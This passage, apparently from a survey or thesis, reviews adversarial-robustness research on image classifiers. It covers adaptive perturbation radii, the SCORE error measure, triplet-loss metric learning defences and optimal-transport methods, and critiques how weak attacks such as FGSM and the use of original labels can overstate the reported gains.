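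Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured distances in finite datasets, not in the underlying distribution. They argue that images close to another class are too rare to appear in test sets. That is a good reason to expect high test accuracy, but an attacker can create rare images deliberately. Yang and colleagues used a radius of 0.1 on MNIST, and label changes at 0.3 do not show that this smaller radius is unsafe.

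### A radius for each image

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, argue instead that the usual balls on CIFAR-10 do overlap once one counts images outside the training set. Their example is a picture of a bird whose ball of radius 8/255 contains pictures of a deer. A network that kept the label "bird" throughout the ball would misclassify those pictures. Other images could keep their label under much larger changes.

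Their method therefore gives each training image its own radius and updates it on every pass through the data. It tries an attack slightly larger than the current radius. If the network still gives the right label, the radius grows. If the larger attack succeeds but one at the current radius fails, the radius stays the same. If both succeed, the radius shrinks. The first few passes use one radius for all images, because an untrained network's random answers would otherwise shrink every radius too far.

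On CIFAR-10, the method raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered images from 83.2% to 87.3% but lowered its accuracy under a strong PGD attack from 42.4% to 41.2%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, accuracy on unaltered images rose by 8.8 points and accuracy under attack fell by 2.8 points. The ImageNet results for a ResNet-50 show more clearly where accuracy rose and fell. In that experiment, the fixed-radius network was trained with a radius of 16/255.

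| Radius of the test attack | Accuracy with a fixed training radius | Accuracy with adaptive radii |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 51.0% | 62.7% |
| 4/255 | 50.9% | 61.5% |
| 8/255 | 49.1% | 54.6% |
| 12/255 | 44.7% | 39.9% |
| 16/255 | 35.8% | 22.7% |

Adaptive radii improved accuracy against small attacks but reduced it against large ones. Some of the drop at 16/255 could be an improvement, if the attack changed what the image shows and the network rightly changed its answer. The test can't distinguish such cases from errors because it uses the original labels.

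A more basic weakness is that the rule sets each radius according to where the network's prediction changes. Ideally, the radius would stop just short of ε*(x), the distance at which people would see another class. If the network is already too invariant, it still classifies an image as a bird when people would call it a deer, and the rule then enlarges the radius. Balaji and colleagues did find that images with small radii often looked ambiguous to them, so the network's boundary was some guide to the human one.

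Related methods adjust the margin, the distance from an image to the point where the network's answer changes. *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (2023) describes max-margin adversarial training, which widens the margin of each correctly classified image up to a set maximum. In *Helper-Based Adversarial Training*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that ordinary adversarial training widens margins too far in some directions. They added wrongly labelled examples to training, which improved accuracy without reducing robustness. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) also reports excessive margins and uses a second network as a teacher to obtain more moderate ones. Both works judge margins by accuracy and robustness, and these measures can miss digits or photographs that the dataset leaves out.

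Researchers still disagree about how to train on images near the decision boundary. Some methods give them more weight, and others give them less weight or smaller changes. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, tested how much these images matter on CIFAR-10. They selected images that the network classified correctly but that an attack of only 0.8/255 could make it misclassify. Reducing the changes to these images during training, even to zero, had almost no effect on the network's final robustness, and a suitable small change improved its accuracy on unaltered images. Reducing the changes to all the other images badly damaged robustness. This suggests that much of the loss in accuracy brings no gain in measured robustness.

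They propose that a network's inner layers should respond to a change even when its answer should not. By their definition, if an attack moves x to x + Δ, moving a fraction μ of the way should produce a fraction μ of the total change in every layer. To encourage this, they make two altered copies of an image, attack both and blend the results. The prediction for the blend should match the same blend of the predictions for the two unattacked copies. Combined with smaller changes to boundary images, this method gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness than four standard methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The method still requires the same final label across the whole ball, so the conflict remains wherever ε exceeds ε*(x).

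### A robust error that follows the true label

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, remove that requirement from the definition of robust error. Let p(y | x) be the true probability of each label for x, and let p_θ(y | x) be the network's estimate. The usual training objective looks for the x′ in the ball B(x) that maximises

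KL( p(y | x) ‖ p_θ(y | x′) )

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. This compares the network's answer at x′ with the truth at x. If the true probabilities vary within the ball, a network that reproduced them perfectly would still have a positive error. Pang and colleagues replace the objective with the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE, which maximises

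KL( p(y | x′) ‖ p_θ(y | x′) )

Both sides now refer to the same point, so a network that matches the truth everywhere has an error of zero.

The difficulty is that nobody knows p(y | x′) for every altered image. Pang and colleagues partly avoid this by replacing KL with a true distance D, for which they prove

|R − C| ≤ R_SCORE ≤ R + C

Here R is the usual robust error measured with D, and C is the average over inputs of the largest change in the true probabilities within the ball. While R is large, lowering it also lowers the upper limit on SCORE. But a perfect SCORE requires R = C, so pushing R below C makes the network's predictions smoother than the true probabilities. In a one-dimensional example, C was about 0.12, and SCORE began to rise once R fell to about that value. For real images C is unknown, so the result explains why training can go too far but not when to stop.

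In practice they replaced KL with squared error, which a generalised version of the bound supports. Together with limits on extreme loss values, this raised a TRADES network's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 81.5% to 83.8%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, from 49.1% to 49.6%. A larger network trained with a million generated images improved from 86.0% to 88.6% on unaltered images and from 60.7% to 61.0% under attack, but other training settings also changed in that comparison.

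A version of SCORE that counts mistakes would record an error if f(x′) ≠ O(x′) for any x′ in the ball. It would catch both sensitivity and invariance attacks, and in the artificial task from the previous section it would favour the oracle's rule at every radius. But for their evaluation, Pang and colleagues assume that the most likely true label never changes within the ball. Under that assumption, their measure is identical to the usual robust error, and invariance attacks inside the ball cannot exist. Their reported gains are therefore only in accuracy and in robustness to sensitivity attacks.

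### Standing in for the oracle at larger radii

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, drop this assumption. They treat changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 as imperceptible, but argue that a ball of radius 16/255 contains both images that keep their true label and images that partly lose it. When they doubled the radius used in ordinary adversarial training from 8/255 to 16/255, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 81.1% to 64.9%. They attribute the fall to conflicting labels, as when an attacked image of a frog begins to look like a deer but is still labelled a frog in training.

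Their method, oracle-aligned adversarial training, should keep the network's answer constant when an attacked image keeps its true label and let the answer change when the label changes. Asking people to label every attacked image would be too expensive, so they use two substitutes. They find images that may have changed class by running a strong gradient attack on the network being trained, because attacks on robust networks tend to produce features of the new class. They then train the network towards a blend of its predictions for the original image and for a more strongly attacked copy. They find images that keep their label by running an attack that raises the loss but is penalized for visible change, as measured by LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. Training alternates between the two kinds of image once the radius has grown to three quarters of its final size.

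With a large network on CIFAR-10, the method reached 85.3% accuracy on unaltered images, against 85.4% for AWP, the leading earlier defence in the comparison. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, it reached 58.0% against AWP's 56.2%. Under gradient-free attacks at 16/255, which mostly preserve the true label, it reached 35.3% against AWP's 30.9%. High-contrast images usually kept their apparent class at large radii, while low-contrast ones lost it sooner. The method's advantage over AWP grew with contrast, as it should if the method mainly protects images whose label has not changed.

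The evaluation did not collect human labels for the attacked images or count invariance errors directly. The blended target also relies on the network's own predictions, so if the network fails to detect a change of class, the target may be wrong too. The method already uses a learned distance, LPIPS, as a proxy for whether a change preserves the label, although the L_∞ ball still sets the outer limit. LPIPS could separate the two kinds of image when computed with an adversarially trained network, but not with a standard one.

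## The view that a learned distance can defend against both

Addepalli and colleagues used a learned distance to generate attacked images that would keep their label. Other researchers make a learned distance the main part of the defence. If fixed norms cause the tradeoff because they don't match people's judgments of which images are alike, a defence could instead use a distance that a network learns from labelled examples.

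The argument against fixed norms does not rule out this proposal. Tramèr and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a fully aligned distance, but one that matched human judgment more often than L_∞ does might still reduce the conflict. They also cite Engstrom and colleagues, who found that pairs of images with different true labels but nearly equal logits are common in undefended networks and hard to find in robust ones. A robust network's inner values may therefore reflect some changes that its final answer does not, and metric learning works on those values.

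### The triplet loss

Let h(x) be the embedding that a network computes for an image x. A triplet consists of an anchor x_a, a positive example x_p that should count as similar to it, and a negative example x_n that should not. In ordinary metric learning, the positive comes from the anchor's class and the negative from another class. For a distance D and a margin α, the triplet loss is

L_trip = max(0, D(h(x_a), h(x_p)) − D(h(x_a), h(x_n)) + α)

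The loss is zero once the negative is at least α farther from the anchor than the positive is. Until then, training pulls the positive closer to the anchor and pushes the negative away. Apart from the margin, the condition for zero loss is the inequality that defines an aligned distance. A network with zero loss on every triplet of images that people could label would therefore have learned an aligned distance. In practice, training covers only triplets drawn from a dataset and any attacked images the researchers add.

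The two defences at the centre of this section both measure D by the angle θ between two embeddings:

D(u, v) = 1 − |u · v| / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) = 1 − |cos θ|

The distance is 0 for embeddings that point the same way and 1 for embeddings at right angles, whatever their lengths. Because of the absolute value, embeddings that point in opposite directions also have a distance of 0.

Suppose the anchor's embedding points at 0°, the positive's at 20° and the negative's at 60°. The positive's distance from the anchor is 1 − cos 20° ≈ 0.060, and the negative's is 1 − cos 60° = 0.5. With a margin of 0.5, the loss is 0.060 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.060, so the triplet still contributes to training. With a margin of 0.03, the sum is negative, so the loss is zero and the triplet has no effect on training. The effect of a triplet loss depends heavily on the margin and on the choice of negatives.

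### An attacked image as the anchor

In *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019) first looked at where PGD attacks move an image's embedding. In an undefended CIFAR-10 network, attacked truck images that the network mistook for birds landed in the middle of the unattacked bird images. Adversarial training separated some of them, but most still lay inside the bird cluster.

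Their method adds a triplet loss to adversarial training. The anchor is an image that PGD has attacked, and the positive is a random unaltered image of the same true class. The negative is the unaltered image of another class whose embedding lies closest to the anchor's within a random batch. For each triplet, training minimises

L_ce(f(x′_a), y) + λ₁ L_trip(x′_a, x_p, x_n) + λ₂ L_norm

where L_ce is cross-entropy, x′_a is the attacked anchor and L_norm is the sum of the three embeddings' lengths. On CIFAR-10 they set λ₁ to 2, λ₂ to 0.001 and the margin to 0.03, and searched for each negative among 500 images.

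Making the attacked image the anchor puts it in both distances, so training pulls it towards its true class and pushes it away from the nearest wrong one. If the unaltered image were the anchor and the attacked image the positive, the loss would contain no distance between the attacked image and the wrong class. Because the margin is small, it matters that training searches for a close negative. In the worked example, the negative at 60° contributed nothing at a margin of 0.03, but a negative at 15° would give a loss of about 0.056.

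Mao and colleagues tested both choices on CIFAR-10 using PGD with a radius of 8/255 and 20 random restarts. They also compared their method with logit pairing, which pulls the logits of an image and its attacked copy together but uses no negative. The last column of the table comes from *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which later tested two of the networks.

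| Training method | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 restarts | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14% | 45.21% | 44.04% |
| Logit pairing | 89.79% | 45.98% | not tested |
| Triplet loss, attacked anchor, close negative | 86.21% | 50.03% | 47.41% |
| Triplet loss, unaltered anchor, close negative | 86.19% | 49.15% | not tested |
| Triplet loss, attacked anchor, random negative | 81.02% | 45.55% | not tested |

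Almost all of the gain over adversarial training depended on close negatives. The choice of anchor changed the result by less than one point, which may be within the noise. Mao and colleagues report 51.59% in one experiment and 50.46% in another for what appears to be the same setting of 500 candidate negatives, both under PGD without the extra restarts.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in that paper, combines two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes with two other attacks, one of which uses no gradients. An image counts as misclassified if any of the four succeeds. Under AutoAttack, the triplet network's lead over adversarial training shrank from 4.8 points to 3.4. Many other defences did much worse. The robust accuracy of one that restricted a network's hidden space fell from a reported 32.32% to 0.28%. Rearranging the embedding does not by itself make a network robust,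 and the triplet method may owe much of its robustness to the adversarial training it builds on.

The gains in accuracy were smaller on the other two datasets. On MNIST, accuracy under the restarted attack rose from 93.87% to 96.79%, which removed almost half of the errors. On Tiny ImageNet, it rose only from 19.25% to 20.47%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by almost four points.

Mao and colleagues also tested the learned distance more directly. They classified attacked images by a vote among their 50 nearest neighbours in the embedding, without using the network's last layer. On CIFAR-10, this method classified 51.74% of attacked images correctly with the triplet loss and 47.46% without it. The networks had trained only on L_∞ attacks, but the triplet loss also helped against attacks measured in other norms. Under an L_0 attack on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 40.4% to 48.6%,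 and under an L_2 version of PGD, from 36.8% to 41.1%.

All of these tests use sensitivity attacks. The learned distance also inherits a weakness from the norm, because the method gives an attacked image the same label as the original. If the L_∞ ball contains an image that people would put in a different class, the triplet loss pulls that image's embedding towards the wrong class. The MNIST experiments used a radius of 0.3, which is large enough to change the true label of some digits. Some of the three-point gain on MNIST could therefore reflect greater invariance, but Mao and colleagues did not test for this.

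Li, Yi and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training with Triplet Loss*, proposed a similar method. Their anchor is also an attacked image, but the positive is the original image before the attack, and the negative comes from the class that the network mistakes the anchor for. They measured distance with the L_∞ norm between the outputs of the network's last fully connected layer instead of an angle. Adding their triplet loss to an earlier CIFAR-10 defence reduced its error from 20.0% to 15.1% under FGSM, and from 20.9% to 13.4% under an iterated attack designed for that defence. The defence relies on hiding useful gradients from the attacker, an approach that Li and colleagues say later attacks have broken, so these figures may overstate its robustness.

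Networks that they trained on FGSM and related gradient attacks had almost no robustness to the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes a mistake. Adding the triplet loss did not fix this. A defence that does well against FGSM may therefore still fail against the Carlini and Wagner attack.

### Attacks on the learned distance

A learned distance is computed by a network, so an attacker can target it too. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning*, Panum, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied networks that classify an image by finding the labelled image with the closest embedding. On three standard datasets, networks with ordinary training were at least 59.1% accurate, but PGD reduced their accuracy to 4.0% or less. The attack barely changed the image, yet moved its embedding close to that of an image from another class. In *Towards Adversarially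 Robust Deep Metric Learning*, Ke (2025) found that such networks are also vulnerable when their embeddings are used to cluster images, a use that earlier work on robustness had neglected.

Training a distance to be robust is harder than training a robust classifier, because the loss on one image depends on the other images in its triplet. Panum and colleagues attacked one member of each pair or triplet at a time during training. On SOP, a dataset of product photographs, their network found an image of the right class for 53.6% of attacked images at an L_∞ radius of 0.01. The best ordinarily trained network did so for 71.8% of unattacked images. They report that robust training had little effect on accuracy for unattacked images.

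Later defences for image retrieval lose more accuracy on unaltered images. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) reports losses of about 15 to 26 points on SOP and on CUB, a collection of bird photographs. These defences train at a radius of 8/255, about three times the radius Panum and colleagues used, which may explain part of the difference.

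Panum and colleagues distinguish such systems from the classifiers of Mao and Li, where the triplet loss only supplements training and the network still classifies images with its usual last layer. An attacker cannot fool those classifiers just by changing which image is nearest. But the results on retrieval show that a distance learned from unaltered images can be as fragile as an ordinary classifier. If a defender replaced L_∞ with such a distance, a tiny change to the pixels could distort the new measure.

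### Adding invariance attacks to the loss

Ovalle and colleagues extended the triplet defence to invariance attacks. Their paper appeared as a preprint in 2022 and then as a two-page student abstract at the AAAI conference in 2023, where Ovalle and colleagues call the results "preliminary". For each training image x_a with label y, they minimise the sum of four terms:

- L_ce(f(x_a), y), the cross-entropy on the unaltered image.
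- λ₁ L_trip(x_a, x′_p, x_n), a triplet loss in which the positive x′_p is a sensitivity attack.
- λ₂ L_trip(x_a, x″_p, x_n), a triplet loss in which the positive x″_p is an invariance attack.
- λ₃ L_norm, a penalty on the lengths of the embeddings.

Both triplets use an unaltered image as the anchor and an unaltered image from another class as the negative x_n. The distance is 1 − |cos θ|, as in Mao and colleagues' work. Since this distance ignores the length of the embeddings, the last term can shrink them without changing the angles between them. The printed term also includes x′_n, an image the paper never defines, where one would expect x″_p.

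The arrangement resembles the variant with an unaltered anchor that Mao and colleagues had found slightly weaker. Another difference is that Mao and colleagues applied cross-entropy to the attacked image, while the printed loss of Ovalle and colleagues applies it only to the unaltered one. But Ovalle and colleagues used adversarial training with FGSM as their baseline, so they presumably applied cross-entropy to attacked images too.

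The experiment used one FGSM attack and one invariance attack for every MNIST digit. The invariance attacks follow the automated method of Tramèr and colleagues. Given a digit, the method takes training images of other classes, rotates and shifts them slightly, and picks the one closest to the digit in the chosen norm. It then changes the digit to look more like that image. The L_0 version divides the differing pixels into clusters and copies only some of the clusters, to keep the change small. The method doesn't use a classifier, and an attack succeeds if people see a different digit.

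Tramèr and colleagues needed minutes for each example. At one minute each, the 70,000 digits in MNIST would take a single machine about seven weeks. Ovalle and colleagues do not explain how they managed this or state the norm for the invariance attacks, the radius of either attack, the network, the margin or the weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃.

They report the average accuracy over three training runs with different random seeds:

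| Training method | Unaltered digits | FGSM | Invariance attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with FGSM | 99.02% | 98.95% | 85.67% |
| With the sensitivity triplet added | 99.38% | 99.17% | 82.49% |
| With both triplets added | 99.09% | 98.98% | 87.80% |

The sensitivity triplet lowered accuracy on the invariance attacks by 3.18 points. Adding the invariance triplet then raised it by 5.31 points, to 2.13 above the baseline. Ovalle and colleagues conclude that their method improves the defence against both attacks. Against FGSM, however, the network with both triplets beat the baseline by only 0.03 points, or three images in 10,000, and did worse than the network with only the sensitivity triplet.

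If the test covered all 10,000 MNIST test digits, a difference of 2.13 points is 213 digits, too many to attribute to the choice of test images. Retraining with another seed could still change the result by that much. Ovalle and colleagues do not report each run's result, so readers cannot tell whether the three seeds agreed. They also did not train a network with only the invariance triplet to see whether the gain depends on both triplets.

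### Positive or negative

A more serious problem is that the loss uses the invariance attack as a positive, which treats it as similar to the image it came from. A successful invariance attack changes the image's true label, so the two images should be treated as different. If the anchor is a 3 and the altered image shows a 5, the loss trains the network to give the 5 nearly the same embedding as the 3.

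The earlier example shows how much this choice matters. The anchor is still at 0°, the ordinary positive at 20° and the ordinary negative at 60°, and the margin is still 0.5. In this version, the network places an invariance attack at 10°, close to the anchor it came from.

| Role of the invariance attack | Distance to positive | Distance to negative | Loss | What training does to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
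| Positive | 0.015 | 0.500 | 0.015 | pulls it towards 0° |
| Negative | 0.060 | 0.015 | 0.545 | pushes it away from 0° |

The loss is about 0.015 when the attack is the positive, so the embedding counts as almost right, but about 0.545 when the attack is the negative. With the other embeddings fixed, the altered digit would have to move from 10° to about 64° to bring that larger loss to zero. A defender wants the larger loss when people read the altered digit as a new class. Chen, Ji and Evans made the same choice for text in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, which uses obstinate examples as negatives.

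The harm from giving an attack the wrong role depends on settings that Ovalle and colleagues leave out. With Mao and colleagues' margin of 0.03 and the same negative at 60°, treating the attack as a positive would give a loss of zero, so there would be no pull. A closer negative or a larger margin would restore the pull.

An altered digit would be a correct positive if the anchor shared its new true label. For example, if the anchor is an ordinary 5 and the positive is a 3 that an attack has turned into a 5, pulling them together would teach the network to recognise the altered digit. The printed notation allows this pairing, since it does not specify which image each attack started from. But Ovalle and colleagues describe the positive only as a perturbed image, and say that the loss brings adversarial and natural samples closer together. They do not mention choosing a positive by its new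 label, so it is more likely that they paired each altered digit with its own source.

### Which label counts as correct

The accuracy figures have the same ambiguity. The correct answer for an altered digit could be the label of the original digit, the label of the training image that the attack copied from, or the label that people give to the result. Ovalle and colleagues do not say which they used, and they report no human study.

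Tramèr and colleagues showed how far these scores can diverge. They tested a network with a certified defence on 100 digits that their automated attack had changed by up to 0.4 in the L_∞ norm. The network gave the original label for 96% of them, but its label matched the one people chose for only 63%.

Suppose first that Ovalle and colleagues scored their networks by the original labels. A high score is then desirable on altered digits that people still read as before, but on digits that people now read differently, it means that the invariance attack succeeded. Let A be the accuracy by original labels and c the share of altered digits that people now read differently. The original label is correct for only 1 − c of the images, so if A exceeds 1 − c, a share of at least A − (1 − c) of the network's answers must be wrong. Its agreement with people is therefore at most 2 − A − c.

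In the experiments of Tramèr and colleagues, at least 70% of the people judging an image agreed on a new label for 37% of automated attacks at an L_∞ radius of 0.4, and for 55% of L_0 attacks. For the certified network, the formula gives a limit of 67% at c = 0.37, just above the 63% that they measured. Applying the same two shares to the results of Ovalle and colleagues gives these limits:

| Training method | Accuracy, if by original labels | Highest possible agreement with people, c = 37% | Highest possible agreement with people, c = 55% |
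|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with FGSM | 85.67% | 77.3% | 59.3% |
| With the sensitivity triplet added | 82.49% | 80.5% | 62.5% |
| With both triplets added | 87.80% | 75.2% | 57.2% |

The network with the best reported score now has the lowest limit. The limits do not show how the three networks would actually rank, but a rise in this score would not be evidence of a better defence against invariance attacks.

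Scoring by the class of the copied image would cause the opposite problem. If people accept the new class for only 55% of the altered digits, a network that gives the new class for 87.80% of them must include at least 32.8% where people don't clearly agree. Some of those images still look like the original digit, and changing the answer for them would be a sensitivity failure.

Only labels from people, or a test restricted to attacks that people had confirmed, would directly support the paper's conclusion. In that case, the network with both triplets would have recognised more of the altered digits than the baseline did, with almost the same accuracy under FGSM, which would be a small exception to the tradeoff.

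It is unclear from the results which labels they used. The rise from the invariance triplet would be expected if they used the original labels, because the loss apparently trains the network to treat an altered digit like its source. The fall from the sensitivity triplet fits human labels better, since it would then be another case of a defence against small changes making a network too invariant. With original labels, the fall would mean the sensitivity triplet had made the network more responsive to the alterations, contrary to what Tramèr and colleagues would predict.

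Ovalle and colleagues also projected the embeddings of FGSM images onto two dimensions. With the invariance triplet, these images formed tighter and rounder groups, which the researchers took as a sign that the network could better identify perturbed images. But the plots show only sensitivity attacks, so they leave out 3s altered so that people now read them as 5s. A tight group of attacked 3s is desirable if it contains only images that people read as 3s, but harmful if it also contains these altered digits.

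### The weakness of FGSM as a test

Even the result on sensitivity attacks is uncertain, because FGSM takes only one gradient step. In Mao and colleagues' tests at a radius of 0.3, an undefended MNIST network classified 34.48% of digits correctly under FGSM, but none under PGD with 40 steps. Li and colleagues' results suggest that a network can also learn to resist FGSM in particular.

The accuracies near 99% are a reason for caution. Goodfellow and colleagues' network, which also trained on FGSM, misclassified 17.9% of attacked digits at a radius of 0.25. Mao and colleagues' adversarially trained network misclassified 2.69% under FGSM at 0.3, compared with 0.76% of unaltered digits. In Ovalle and colleagues' experiment, FGSM lowered the baseline's accuracy by only 0.07 points. The researchers may have used a small radius or a better network, or their networks may have learned to make this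 one attack ineffective. A test with PGD or AutoAttack at a stated radius could distinguish these explanations.

Both their attacks still depend on L_p norms. FGSM changes each pixel by a fixed amount, and the invariance attack searches for the nearest image of another class under L_0 or L_∞. The learned distance affects how the network arranges these images, but not which images it trains on. Ovalle and colleagues nevertheless present their framework as a way to produce adversarial samples outside an L_p ball, by treating robustness as an optimal transport problem that metric learning solves. Their printed loss contains no transport plan and no cost of moving one distribution onto another.

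## What optimal transport adds to adversarial regularisation

Optimal transport is the theory of moving one collection of things onto another at the lowest total cost. Researchers have used it to bring the embeddings of clean and attacked images together, to limit how far an attacker may change one image, and to calculate the lowest robust error any classifier could reach. Each use requires choosing a cost for each move, and that cost can fail to match human judgement, just as an L_p norm can.

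### The cheapest plan

Suppose a network maps each image of a digit to a single number, with a clean 3 at 0 and a clean 5 at 10. A sensitivity attack on both images moves the 3 to 2 and the 5 to 9. The ground cost, which is what optimal transport charges for moving one point to another, is the distance between the points in this example.

| | Attacked 3, at 2 | Attacked 5, at 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean 3, at 0 | 2 | 9 |
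| Clean 5, at 10 | 8 | 1 |

Each clean point holds half of the mass to be moved, and each attacked point must receive half. A transport plan T lists how much mass goes from each clean point to each attacked one. Sending each digit to its own attacked copy costs ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5. Crossing them over costs ½ × 9 + ½ × 8 = 8.5, and every mixture of the two plans costs something in between. The lowest possible cost, 1.5, is the Wasserstein distance between the clean and attacked points. In general,

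W(α, β) = min over T of Σ T_ij C_ij

where C_ij is the ground cost from point i to point j, and the rows and columns of T must add up to the masses in α and β.

Finding the exact minimum is slow when there are many points. Entropic smoothing speeds it up by adding to the objective σ times the KL divergence between T and the plan that spreads mass evenly over all pairs. With σ = 5, the plan in the example sends 80% of each digit's mass to its own copy and 20% to the other. With σ = 1, it sends 99.9% to its own copy. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds the smoothed plan by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix until both have the right totals.

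Smoothing has a side effect, which is that even two identical distributions have a positive cost. The Sinkhorn divergence subtracts it:

S_σ(α, β) = W_σ(α, β) − ½ W_σ(α, α) − ½ W_σ(β, β)

If the ground cost is squared distance and σ is very large, only the squared distance between the averages of the two distributions remains. With a smaller σ, the shapes of the distributions also matter.

### Aligning clean and attacked embeddings

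Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021), in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, borrow an idea from domain adaptation, where a classifier trained on labelled data from one source has to work on related data from another. They treat clean and attacked images as the two sources. Their method, Sinkhorn Adversarial Training (SAT), attacks each batch of images X with PGD to get X′ and then minimises

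L_ce(f(X′), y) + S_σ(f(X), f(X′))

The first term is ordinary adversarial training with the original labels y. The second pulls the two sets of embeddings together, using squared distance as the ground cost.

To compare defences at many radii, Bouniot and colleagues average the accuracy over all radii from 0 to ε_max, which they call the area under the accuracy curve (AUAC):

AUAC = (1/ε_max) ∫₀^ε_max accuracy(ε) dε

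The table gives their results for a large network trained at a radius of 8/255, with ε_max = 16/255. The trust-region attack searches for the smallest change that causes a mistake. The middle row is ATDA, an earlier defence that aligns only the means and covariances of the two sets.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, trust-region | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, trust-region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
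| Adversarial training | 49.37% | 52.05% | 27.27% | 27.25% |
| ATDA | 46.19% | 50.94% | 28.59% | 30.15% |
| SAT | 51.93% | 56.29% | 29.69% | 27.80% |

SAT had the best score in three of the four columns. With a smaller network on CIFAR-10, its lead over adversarial training under PGD was only 0.08 points.

The amount of smoothing, σ, mattered more than the choice of defence. On CIFAR-100, SAT's AUAC was 29.69% at σ = 1 but 4.16% at σ = 0.01, below the 6.03% of an undefended network. The version with the least smoothing, which is closest to exact optimal transport, performed worst. The Sinkhorn algorithm needs more steps when σ is small, and Bouniot and colleagues ran 50, so inaccurate transport plans may explain part of the failure.

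Bouniot and colleagues also report AUAC up to 30/255, where SAT scored 35.12% on CIFAR-10 under PGD and adversarial training scored 31.54%. Together with the scores up to 16/255, these figures imply average accuracies of 15.9% and 11.2% between 16/255 and 30/255. SAT therefore led by 4.7 points in this range, compared with 2.6 points up to 16/255. But they chose 30/255 because the class of an image becomes "severely altered" beyond it, and their example at that radius is already hard to recognise. AUAC counts the original label as correct at every radius, so some of SAT's extra score could come from answers that people would no longer give.

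They did not test SAT with AutoAttack, and their PGD results may overstate robustness. They report 32.32% accuracy at 8/255 for the defence that restricts a network's hidden space, but AutoAttack cut that figure to 0.28%.

### Using transport to make the attacks

*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) changes the images, within an L_∞ radius of 8/255, to increase the transport distance, whereas SAT changes the network to reduce it. Feature scattering then trains the network to give the changed images their original labels. The ground cost is one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings.

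Zhang and Wang's search for attacks doesn't use labels, because they wanted to avoid label leaking, in which the pattern an attack adds to an image reveals the label and the network learns to rely on the pattern instead of the image. They also wanted each attack to depend on the whole batch, which the transport plan ensures.

On CIFAR-10, their network classified 70.5% of images correctly under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 44.9% for ordinary adversarial training. Under 100 steps of an attack that uses Carlini and Wagner's loss, the figures were 60.6% and 45.4%. When Croce and Hein tested the network with AutoAttack, its accuracy was 36.64%, which is 24 points below the reported 60.6% and below the 44.04% of an ordinary adversarially trained network.

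The four parts of AutoAttack gave very different results on this network:

| Attack | Accuracy of the feature-scattering network |
|---|---|
| PGD variant that raises cross-entropy | 64.42% |
| PGD variant that compares logits, aimed at nine wrong classes | 37.29% |
| Search for the smallest change | 38.48% |
| Random search without gradients | 59.12% |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy, the loss most tests use, failed on slightly more than half of the images that could be attacked successfully. Croce and Hein showed on another defence that large logits can make the gradient of cross-entropy vanish, which stops PGD. Their alternative loss divides one difference between logits by another, so rescaling the logits does not change it.

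This also weakens the evidence that transport caused the gains. Zhang and Wang compared the transport plan with a simpler rule that pairs each image only with its own attacked copy. The plan gave 70.5% accuracy under PGD and the simpler rule 57.5%, but such attacks greatly overestimate the robustness of the full method. Mao and colleagues claimed a smaller gain for their triplet defence, and more of it remained under AutoAttack.

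### A Wasserstein ball around each image

A transport distance can also replace the L_p norm as the limit on an attacker. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) treats the brightness of an image as mass spread over its pixels. To measure the distance between two images, it multiplies the brightness moved by how far it moves, and takes the smallest total that turns one image into the other. A radius of 0.1 allows an attacker to move 10% of the brightness by one pixel. Shifting a whole digit sideways by one pixel is a large change in L_∞ but a modest one in this distance.

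An attack at radius 0.1 reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. Adversarial training with the same attack raised accuracy under attack to 76%, with 80.7% on unaltered images. But the attack was weak. Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, showed that at a radius where the original attack left the defended network with 82% accuracy, a stronger attack left it with 20%. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, traced part of the weakness to the step that moves a point back into the ball, which was approximate and moved the point too far inwards. With an exact step, their attack cut a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.4% at a radius of 0.005, where the earlier attack had left 65.6%.

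Hu and colleagues also found a flaw in the distance itself. Wong and colleagues rescale every image to the same total brightness before comparing, so a dimmed image is at distance zero from the original. Dividing all pixel values by 30 made their defended MNIST network misclassify 86% of test digits. Hu and colleagues therefore required the total brightness to stay fixed.

Even with this correction, training in the Wasserstein ball gave little protection against the harmless changes that had motivated it. On MNIST digits rotated by 20 degrees, an ordinary network was 91.9% accurate and the Wasserstein-trained one 79.1%. On CIFAR-10 images rotated by the same amount, the Wasserstein-trained network was more accurate, at 70.6% against 64.1%, but the only large gain was against blur. Hu and colleagues suggest that the radius their training could handle was too small.

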